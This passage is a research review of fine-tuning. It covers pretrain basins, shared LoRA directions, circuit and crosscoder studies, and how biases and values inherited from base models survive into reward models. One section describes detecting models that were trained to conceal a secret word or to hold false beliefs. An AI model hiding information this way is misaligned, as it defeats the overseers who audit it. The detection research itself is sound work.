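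| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.14 | 97.94 | 98.06 | 53% |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 67.04 | 65.79 | 66.37 | 47% |

Using five checkpoints beat using one in every row, but the advantage is modest. It removes about 8% of the errors on CIFAR-100 with supervised pretraining, and about 6% on SUN-397. It is also expensive because it requires pretraining five times. (A later section covers other evidence on separate pretraining.) As expected, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found no significant barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so these networks all stayed in the pre-train basin.

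Snapshot Ensembles is an older method that gets several networks out of one training run by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a first network in the normal way and saved it. They then raised the learning rate to move the network away from where it had settled, lowered the rate gradually until the network settled somewhere else, and saved that network too. Four such cycles give an ensemble of five networks, including the first. The networks stay in the basin when the learning rate is low and the cycles are short, but they can leave it when the rate is high and the cycles are long.

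When the networks barely moved, they were too alike for the ensemble to gain much. When they left the basin, each was worse than the one before, although its accuracy on the training images stayed at the maximum or rose. The networks were fitting the training images more closely and losing the general knowledge from pretraining that had helped them with new images. The best setting was in between, where the networks varied more than with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed in the basin.

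Since each snapshot starts from the last one, later networks move further and further from the pretrained weights, even at a moderate learning rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed StarSSE to prevent this. It also begins by fine-tuning one network in the normal way, but then trains four copies of that network separately for one cycle each, so they spread out from the first like the points of a star. Because no network is more than one cycle from the centre, their quality stays about the same, and training can use a higher learning rate to spread them further apart.

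StarSSE did better than Snapshot Ensembles in all six cases. The share of the gap it closed varied a lot, and on CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining it did worse than fine-tuning five networks from one checkpoint. It was also less reliable than that simpler method on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy versions of CIFAR-100, which is a serious weakness because an ensemble is most needed on unfamiliar inputs.

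Another of their results suggests that networks in the same basin differ only in limited ways. With self-supervised pretraining on CIFAR-100, averaging the weights of the five StarSSE networks gave a single network as accurate as their ensemble, so one model could provide whatever accuracy the ensemble gained from its members' differences.

Good models also exist outside the pre-train basin, since the networks from the other four checkpoints lie outside it and work just as well, but they are hard to reach from a given checkpoint. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that their methods failed because the training used only the loss on the new task, and nothing in it indicated when it was destroying what the network had learned in pretraining. They don't settle whether a better method could leave the basin without this damage. Using CLIP, the larger model that Bommasani and colleagues also used,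 they confirmed that StarSSE beats ordinary one-checkpoint ensembles, but they had no comparison with separately pretrained versions of CLIP because it would have been too expensive. Their experiments are also all on images, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for language models.

### Do all fine-tunes move along the same few directions?

A basin could be wide and still let weights move far in only a few directions. Kaushik and colleagues argue that networks with the same architecture tend to use the same small set of directions in weight space, whatever their training data. They call this set a universal subspace.

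Kaushik and colleagues' largest test on a language model used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different task. An adapter is the small addition to the model's weights that LoRA learns. For each layer, they took the same LoRA matrix from all 500 adapters, stacked the matrices together and subtracted an average. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the stacked numbers vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. By this measure, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in every layer. Each adapter is therefore roughly the average plus its own mixture of these shared directions. Storing the directions once, with a short list of coefficients for each adapter, took 19 times less memory than storing all 500 adapters.

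To test whether the directions matter for what the models do, the researchers used them to rebuild adapters for nine tasks that they had left out when finding the directions. They scored the answers by how much of their wording matched the reference answers. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 with directions taken from 50 other adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. In a separate check, the researchers rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and these did much worse.

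So the common directions are useful even for a task that wasn't used to find them. But the nine tasks came from the same collection as the other 500 or so, which makes the result weaker evidence about very different fine-tunes.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from things that the 500 adapters had in common before they saw any data. One of these is the base. For small moves, a model's output changes roughly as

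f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + g(x) · (W − W₀)

where W₀ is the base's weights and g(x) is the gradient at the base, which records how much the output for input x would respond to a nudge in each weight. To the extent that this holds, every training step is a combination of the gradients for the training examples. The gradients depend on the base, so the base determines the directions that fine-tuning can use, and the new data determine how far to go along each. Kaushik and colleagues use the same approximation in the theoretical part of their paper, though they stress that it only motivates their hypothesis and doesn't prove it.

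A shared starting matrix might also account for part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. The adapters' names suggest that each has rank 16, so a single adapter can use at most 16 directions in a layer. It is still surprising that 500 of them mostly fit into 16, since 500 unrelated adapters could use up to 8,000 if the layer had room. But LoRA starts the matrix A from random numbers. If all 500 training runs used the same random numbers, and training changed A only a little, the A matrices would share 16 directions from the outset. This can't explain a similar pattern in B, which starts at zero. It also doesn't easily explain the reconstruction scores, because 50 adapters should have been enough to find directions that were identical in all of them.

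Kaushik and colleagues also decomposed the complete weights of 50 fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, but this analysis has a different problem. The simplest version of their method subtracts a single average for each row or column of a weight matrix. This leaves most of the base model's weights in the data, so the 50 matrices are bound to share many directions because they are near-copies of the same matrix.

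The best evidence that a shared base is only part of the explanation comes from nine ResNet-50 networks, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, including medical scans, faces and house numbers. Networks rebuilt from common directions averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. If this holds up, the architecture limits where trained weights end up, and pretraining a new base with the same architecture wouldn't remove the limit. But nine networks are very few for such a claim, and this collection scored poorly on Kaushik and colleagues' own measure of whether a collection is good enough to find the subspace.

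A method like this is also better at finding what models have in common than what sets one apart. If only one adapter in 500 moves in a particular direction, that direction accounts for a tiny share of the total variation, and the method is likely to discard it. In another of the paper's tests, which rebuilt five ResNet-50 networks, the losses were very uneven. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 98.83% on satellite images, but from 93.5% to 83.8% on breeds of cats and dogs. The average across the five networks understates how much accuracy the cat and dog network lost.

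### Different faces from the same directions

Even if fine-tunes share a few directions, the resulting models can be very different. With 16 directions and only two settings for each, high or low, a single layer has 65,536 possible combinations. The actual settings are continuous and the model has many layers, so far more combinations are possible.

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a collection of 64,974 LoRA adapters in which these differences are easy to see. All the adapters are for one image model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that specialises in realistic portraits. Each adapter makes the model draw one particular artificial face, and most of the 9,256 distinct faces have several adapters. The adapters have rank 1, the lowest possible, and contain 99,648 numbers each.

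Dravid and colleagues had earlier found that a fairly small set of directions was enough to organise this collection, and that mixing them in new proportions could produce adapters for people who weren't in it. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that translates each adapter into a code and back, on a sample of 8,192 adapters. The codes varied along many directions. The leading direction accounted for 3.1% of the variation, the top ten for 11.9%, and the top 256 for only 40.9%. They used all 256 to generate new faces that differed clearly in age, gender and hair.

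Grävinghoff and colleagues' percentages don't refute the universal subspace claim that 16 directions are enough, because the two studies measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues looked at the raw weights one layer at a time. Grävinghoff and colleagues looked at an autoencoder's codes for whole adapters, and nothing in its training encouraged it to pack the variation into a few directions. Variation that fits into a few directions in each layer could also need many more in total if the layers vary independently. The number of directions therefore depends heavily on where and how one counts them.

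Individual directions can also have a recognisable meaning. Grävinghoff and colleagues estimated a direction for baldness from the adapters' labels, and moving an adapter along it made the person's hairline recede and then disappear while the rest of the face stayed much the same. This worked whether they moved the codes or the raw weights. Directions for gender and glasses also worked well, but the one for an oval face had almost no effect.

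They also added random noise to the adapters' raw weights, scaled to the overall spread of the weights in the collection. With noise at half that spread, most faces were still recognisable. At three quarters, most of the images were no longer faces, and at the full spread none were. The trained adapters are therefore surrounded by settings that don't work, and the effect of a move evidently depends at least as much on its direction as on its size. Some methods for making siblings do rely on random changes to a pretrained model's weights, and a later section describes them.

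### LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

This makes it hard to rank fine-tuning methods by how far they move the weights. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning limits the distance. For example, a LoRA update could change a matrix by 10 units along a single direction, while full fine-tuning changed it by a total of 1 unit spread over thousands of directions. LoRA would then have moved the weights ten times as far while training far fewer parameters. The link between LoRA's "intruder dimensions" and forgetting suggests that the shape of the change can matter more than the distance.

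Reinforcement learning can update all of a model's weights or use LoRA. Some recipes add a KL penalty, which directly limits how far the model's predictions move, but not how far its weights move. The K2-Horizon specialists merged well after reinforcement learning, so this training doesn't always move models out of the region of weight space they share, at least when they all start from a checkpoint as far along in training as that one.

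### Why a small move can have a large effect

Suppose the score a model gives to some answer depends equally on a million weights, so that raising any one of them by 0.001 raises the score by 0.001. If training raises all million weights by 0.001, the score goes up by 1,000. If it moves each weight up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by about 1. The first move has a thousand times the effect of the second, even though both cover the same distance. Training is designed to move the weights in a direction that has an effect, so we should expect fine-tuning to change a model's behavior a lot while moving its weights only a short distance.

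The way language models write can then magnify the change. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, a shift of two percentage points makes "no" the more likely answer. Each word also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different opening may lead to a different conclusion.

Two models in the same basin can still behave differently. The test for a barrier measures average loss or accuracy on a particular set of data. If two models differ completely on one prompt in 10,000, their average accuracy can differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice on a graph. That difference can still matter, for instance if the prompt is a request for help with a crime and only one of the models refuses. The test also can't detect differences in behaviour that its data don't cover, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's answers to requests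 unrelated to that dataset.

Closeness in weights is therefore better evidence of a model's origin than of its behavior. Two linearly connected models very probably have a common ancestor, and averaging their weights may well give a working model. To find out whether they process a text in the same way, researchers have to run both models on it and compare their activations.

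## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on. These numbers are the model's activations, and together they form its internal representation of the text. If a text says "The apple is in Box C", for example, the activations have to record which box the apple is in for the model to answer a question about it later.

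Two kinds of component make the adjustments: attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which are small networks within each layer that transform the information held at a single token. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of these components and their connections that is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. The components are the circuit's nodes, and the connections that feed one component's output into another are its edges.

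Fine-tuning could build new representations and circuits, or it could change how much the model uses the ones it already has. If it mostly does the latter, models fine-tuned from the same base probably share many weaknesses, however different their answers look.

### Comparing two models' internals

The cheapest comparison is a similarity score. A common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run both models on the same texts and, for each model, make a table of how alike its activations are for every pair of texts. In its simplest form,

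CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first model's activations for texts i and j, after subtracting that model's average activation. Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second model. The score is 1 if tables K and L match apart from their scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. If each model had only one neuron, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change the score, so CKA avoids the problem that reordering causes when comparing weights.

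CKA can also miss important differences. The largest patterns in the activations dominate the score, so a small but consequential change barely affects it. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, CKA would still be 1, because it subtracts the average activation before comparing the models.

A linear probe is a more specific tool, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as the contents of Box C, from a model's activations. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they save an activation from one run and insert it into another run on a different text. If the answer changes to fit the first text, the patched component carries information that affects the answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*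 (2025) likewise describes probing as correlational and patching as causal.

### Old circuits in fine-tuned models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used patching to compare Llama-7B, an early base model from Meta, with three models fine-tuned from it. The task was to identify the object in one of seven boxes, given a description of what each box held. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and fixed the output of every other head at its average.

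| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, Llama-7B's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The same heads therefore account for much of the performance of all four models.

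They also work in the same way. Suppose the model reads a text with a question about the third box, and researchers patch the outputs of certain heads from that run into a run on another text, where the question is about the first box. The model then names the third object in the new text. These heads evidently pass on the position of the right object, which other heads use to fetch the object itself. Patching the fetching heads' output from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B was enough to raise its performance to theirs. This could only work if the models encode the information in compatible ways, which nothing in the fine-tuning required.

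Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. They found that the base model's circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, but the unmodified base model already reaches 80% of Goat's accuracy. The circuit's original heads alone provide 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat gained. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so the fine-tuned models seem to have more of the same machinery as well as better-working parts.

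In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ability that seems to vanish after fine-tuning is still in the model. They trained small models to count letters in strings, mostly the letter "a", then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get those answers right by counting the "a"s and adding one.

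Many of the models seem to have kept their old ability and learned only a small addition to it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". The models could no longer report the number of "a"s, but a linear probe could often still recover it from their activations. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old ability and damaged the new one.

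They found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Under one procedure, the share of a model's stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the exact figures are unreliable.

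These experiments made it easy for the model to reuse its old ability. When the number of "b"s indicated the number of "a"s, a wrapper was the easiest solution for the model to learn. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average learning rate used in pretraining, and the higher rate sometimes damaged the old ability. The results show that fine-tuning can hide an ability without deleting it, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

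### Tasks the base model can't do

A base model that can already do a task has a circuit that fine-tuning can improve. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies mostly chose such tasks, so they used arithmetic problems that their base models usually got wrong. Fine-tuning raised the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy from 18% to about 80% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to over 90% on continuing number sequences.

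The researchers scored each edge, or connection between two nodes, by estimating how much the model's output would change if that edge carried the activation from an altered problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores as the circuit, and repeated this at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that changed. Most of the changes were in the middle and later layers. The results were similar for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and for two larger base models of other designs.

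Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components. But part of the difference between nodes and edges comes from the way they are counted. If a head has ten edges in the circuit and loses nine, the count shows nine changed edges and no changed node. An edge can also drop out because its score fell from just above the 5% cut-off to just below it, even though the computation barely changed.

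They found better evidence that the rewiring matters when they gave LoRA a higher rank in the five layers where the edges had changed most, and compared this with giving the same extra rank to five random layers. On the addition and subtraction task, accuracy was 82.7% with the most-changed layers and 77.5% with the random ones. On sequences, it was 92.2% against 81.7%. On multiplication and division, where the base model's accuracy was 40% before fine-tuning, the choice of layers made little difference (96.0% against 95.5%).

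The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the same heads were still useful, and Wang and colleagues also found that most of the nodes stayed. The base model's starting ability may explain why one study emphasises continuity and the other change, but the studies also differ in what the models were trained on. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, not the box task, whereas Wang and colleagues trained each model on the task they then examined. Isolating the effect of starting ability would require applying the same method to the same task, using base models that differ only in how well they do it.

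There is also some doubt about how stable circuits are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model through pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. For most of that time, its measure of how consistently the same components recur was only 7% to 19% for addition. On a task that requires working out who received something in a sentence, the damage from removing the circuit scored 50% to 70% until the end of the main pretraining stage. It fell to between 9% and 13% after training on another 51 billion tokens of selected text, about 1% of the training data, with the same objective. A fairly short stage of further training can therefore change how much a model depends on a circuit, even without teaching it a new kind of task.

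### What chat tuning adds

Studying one circuit at a time shows little about everything else that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder looks for differences without a task in mind. It is an auxiliary network that learns a single dictionary of concepts for two models, using activations from both on the same texts. For each text it works out how active every entry in the dictionary is, then tries to rebuild the two models' activations:

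base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Here fⱼ is the strength of entry j and is the same for both models. Each model has its own vector dⱼ, whose direction represents the entry. Training allows only a few entries, called latents, to be active at once, which encourages each to stand for one recognisable concept. If a latent's vector has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model, its concept appears to be new.

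Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training method makes far too many concepts look new. It keeps the number of active latents low by charging each one a penalty of

fⱼ × (length of dⱼ(base) + length of dⱼ(chat))

This causes two errors. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base vector to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model, because the total penalty is the same either way. For example, one shared latent with strength 1 and vectors of length 2 in each model has a penalty of 4, and two separate latents have a penalty of 2 each, which also adds up to 4.

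The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer. The usual method labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each latent could explain the base model's activations, and most turned out not to be specific to chat. A method called BatchTopK largely solves the problem. It doesn't penalize length, but it allows only a fixed number of latents to be active across a batch of texts, so splitting a concept in two leaves fewer latents for other concepts.

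Many of the remaining chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false claims by the user or questions about the model itself. One of them responded nearly four times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, which ordinary pretraining text mostly lacks.

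To test whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran these through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested removed 50% of the divergence, and the other half removed 6%. Using the crosscoder's whole dictionary removed 78% near the start but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild was at least as informative as the part it captured, so its latents are far from a complete list of what chat tuning changed.

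Newer crosscoders are designed to find more of the differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model and extends the method to models with different architectures, which would allow siblings to be compared with models from another base. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves space for differences, and found latents that explained the new behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. The next best method did so in six, so an older crosscoder's failure to find a difference was weak evidence that there was none.

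### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes a much simpler comparison is enough to show what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues examined 33 models that had each gained one odd trait through earlier training. Some had been trained to treat false facts about baking cakes as true, some had been trained on bad medical or financial advice, and some had been trained to conceal a secret word. One had gained a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

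The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the trait. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences. Then they looked for words that matched the resulting vector, which for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the vector to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model began to offer "a cozy cat coffee".

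GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. With this evidence and up to five test prompts, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the evidence, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the evidence and 1% without.

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by shifting towards that subject on every input. When the researchers restored the original activations along this one direction, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Adding one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, although one of the models then learned the false facts less well.

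Such a constant lean is exactly the kind of change that CKA ignores, so two narrowly tuned siblings could get a high similarity score despite an obvious difference. The lean is also a rather shallow difference, since the base model already knew what a cat was. And it doesn't seem to be typical of fine-tuning in general, because chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. (A later section covers narrow training that changes a model's character more broadly, and the internal direction that researchers have linked to it.)

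### When the old shortcut survives

Old mechanisms that persist through fine-tuning matter most when the base model has learned something wrong. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied this with small photographs in ten classes. They added a tiny box to 60% of the training images. The box's position indicated the class, so a network could use the box instead of the object. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes and tested it in four ways. The table also shows their own fine-tuning method.

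| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Right box, but a picture of something else | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean images but still followed the box whenever there was one. In the last row, the "correct" answer is the class that the box indicates, so a network that ignored boxes would score about 10%. The shortcut never caused a mistake on clean images, so fine-tuning on them didn't push the network to unlearn it. Siblings fine-tuned this way could all keep the shortcut and fail together when it misleads them, and a test on clean images wouldn't reveal this.

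Lubana and colleagues connect this to the barriers between models in weight space. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to an image, such as moving the box, leave both models' performance intact. They conjecture that two models rely on different cues if there is a barrier between them even after accounting for reordered neurons. Their method therefore pushes the network away from its old weights until there is a barrier, and trains it to represent images similarly with and without the box. The method requires knowing what the shortcut is.

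The proof of the conjecture covers only a simplified case, and the other evidence comes from image classifiers with artificial cues. The converse doesn't hold, because models that use different cues can sometimes be linearly connected. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes changed which cues a model used, for instance at a high learning rate, but a high learning rate can also destroy useful features from pretraining.

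### New features or reweighted old ones?

The clearest cases of reweighting are Jain and colleagues' wrappers and the narrow traces, where fine-tuning makes an existing concept active all the time. In box tracking, fine-tuning mostly makes existing parts work better and involves more heads in the task. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the components are mostly old, but the connections between them may be new. This is a more substantial change, though it still depends on what the base model provides.

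The best candidates for new features are the latents that only the chat model seems to have, such as the one for questions about the model itself. But even these may not be new because, according to Minder and colleagues, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different texts. The base model's training data included many stories in which someone asks a character about their fears, and chat tuning may only have taught the model to treat itself as that character.

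Changing how a model uses its existing features can matter as much as adding a new one. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training can leave information in a model's activations while changing how much it affects the model's answers. In the paper's training experiment, 2,000 examples were enough to increase or decrease this effect. Two models fine-tuned from the same base could therefore contain the same information but give different answers, and a probe that found the information in both would not detect the difference in how they use it.

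These tools are better at showing that something from the base model has survived than that something is new. If patching a circuit from the base back into use restores a behaviour, the circuit is clearly still there. But a feature can look new because the crosscoder missed it in the base, or because the researchers examined only one layer. Most of these studies also compare a fine-tuned model only with its base. The main direct comparison between models with the same base involves three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, which shared a circuit for one simple task. That is weak evidence about whether such models also share the features behind their opinions and values.

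## Which biases and values survive fine-tuning?

If models from the same base share opinions and habits of judgement, their answers should show it, even if nobody can find the features responsible. To separate the effect of the base from that of the fine-tuning data, researchers need to fine-tune different bases on the same data, and the same base on different data. Comparing released models isn't enough. Meta's chat models, for example, differ from Google's in both base and fine-tuning data, so either could explain a difference in values.

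### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. One is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

The researchers call their method cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute and T5-11B, an older model from Google, on each of two datasets of instructions with answers. Tulu-2 consists of conversations and was used to train the released chat version of OLMo. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks and was used to train Google's own fine-tuned T5. The researchers ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models.

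They tested every model for 32 biases, mostly by asking two versions of a question. For anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model has the bias that people show, a negative score means it has the opposite bias, and zero means it has no systematic bias. The table gives average scores over the three seeds for four of the biases.

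| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether it is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend on the base and hardly at all on the data. Loss aversion does the reverse, and status-quo bias follows neither. With 32 biases to choose from, some would fit any of these patterns by chance, so Itzhak and colleagues compared whole profiles. They treated each model's scores as a point in space, sorted the models into two groups, either by base or by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which for each model is

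s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and is about 0 if they overlap completely.

They calculated it from the 32 overall scores, and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They also checked six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

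| Grouping | 32 biases | 6,000 scenarios | Llama-2 and Mistral, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base works better every time, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But a score of 0.104 is low. On the 32 biases, models from different bases were only about 12% further apart than models from the same base. The same comparison for instruction data gave 4%. Much of the variation must therefore come from something else, and some of it is chance. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seed and all got 45% or 46% on an exam benchmark, but they scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias.

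The experiment also can't show which property of the base model matters. T5 has separate parts for reading a prompt and writing an answer, while OLMo is a single next-token predictor, so either architecture or pretraining data could explain the result. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which makes the six extra models useful despite their small number. Their result was not statistically significant, but it had little chance of reaching significance because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the correct split can't be expected to beat 95% of random ones.

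The fine-tuning in the main experiment was also fairly light, since the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original T5 scored −0.03 for belief bias, their version trained on Flan averaged 0.10, and Google's version, fully fine-tuned on the whole dataset, scored 0.50. More fine-tuning can evidently produce a much stronger bias. The OLMo base also started near zero, at 0.04, and its released fine-tuned version scored −0.32. So neither base had much belief bias for fine-tuning to preserve, but each seems to have kept a tendency to move in one direction or the other when trained to follow instructions.

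### "Love" and "Freedom" in reward models

Reward models are a good place to look for inherited values because their purpose is to represent the preferences in their training data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 series.

Some of the same researchers had earlier used reward models, which score answers, to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

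To see whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a psychologists' list. Some of these words concern agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "ability"), and others concern communion, meaning relationships ("family", "friendship"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if these are real preferences.

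The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group a little over 60% of the time, so the two kinds of model overlap a lot. Even among the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

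The same split appeared in the language models underneath. The researchers looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the words, and found it in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They then ranked every token by how much it distinguished one instruction-tuned model from the other, using

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The weighting by ½(p + q) is there to remove junk. A token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a trillion in the other has a huge ratio, but neither model will ever write it. If Gemma gave a word 5% and Llama 60%, the score would be about 0.81. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came top and "Love" was last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller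 models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with size.

Base models share some preferences. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 96 requests for a one-word answer to 105 models and recorded the most common answer to each. It also tested four base models, and each already ranked that answer first among the popular ones in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. SFT then made the models settle on it. Two models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore agree because nearly all models do, and using a different base wouldn't necessarily change the answer.

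### How much preference data does it take?

The ten public reward models differed in training data and size as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and repeated the search over every token.

With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, as the Gemma model came to favour words like "choice" and the Llama model words like "families", then stayed about the same for the remaining steps, which were more than half of the total. More data helped. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap, and the choice between two datasets mattered little. The preference tuning of Olmo 3's reasoning version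 used 200,000 pairs, so 100,000 isn't an unusual amount.

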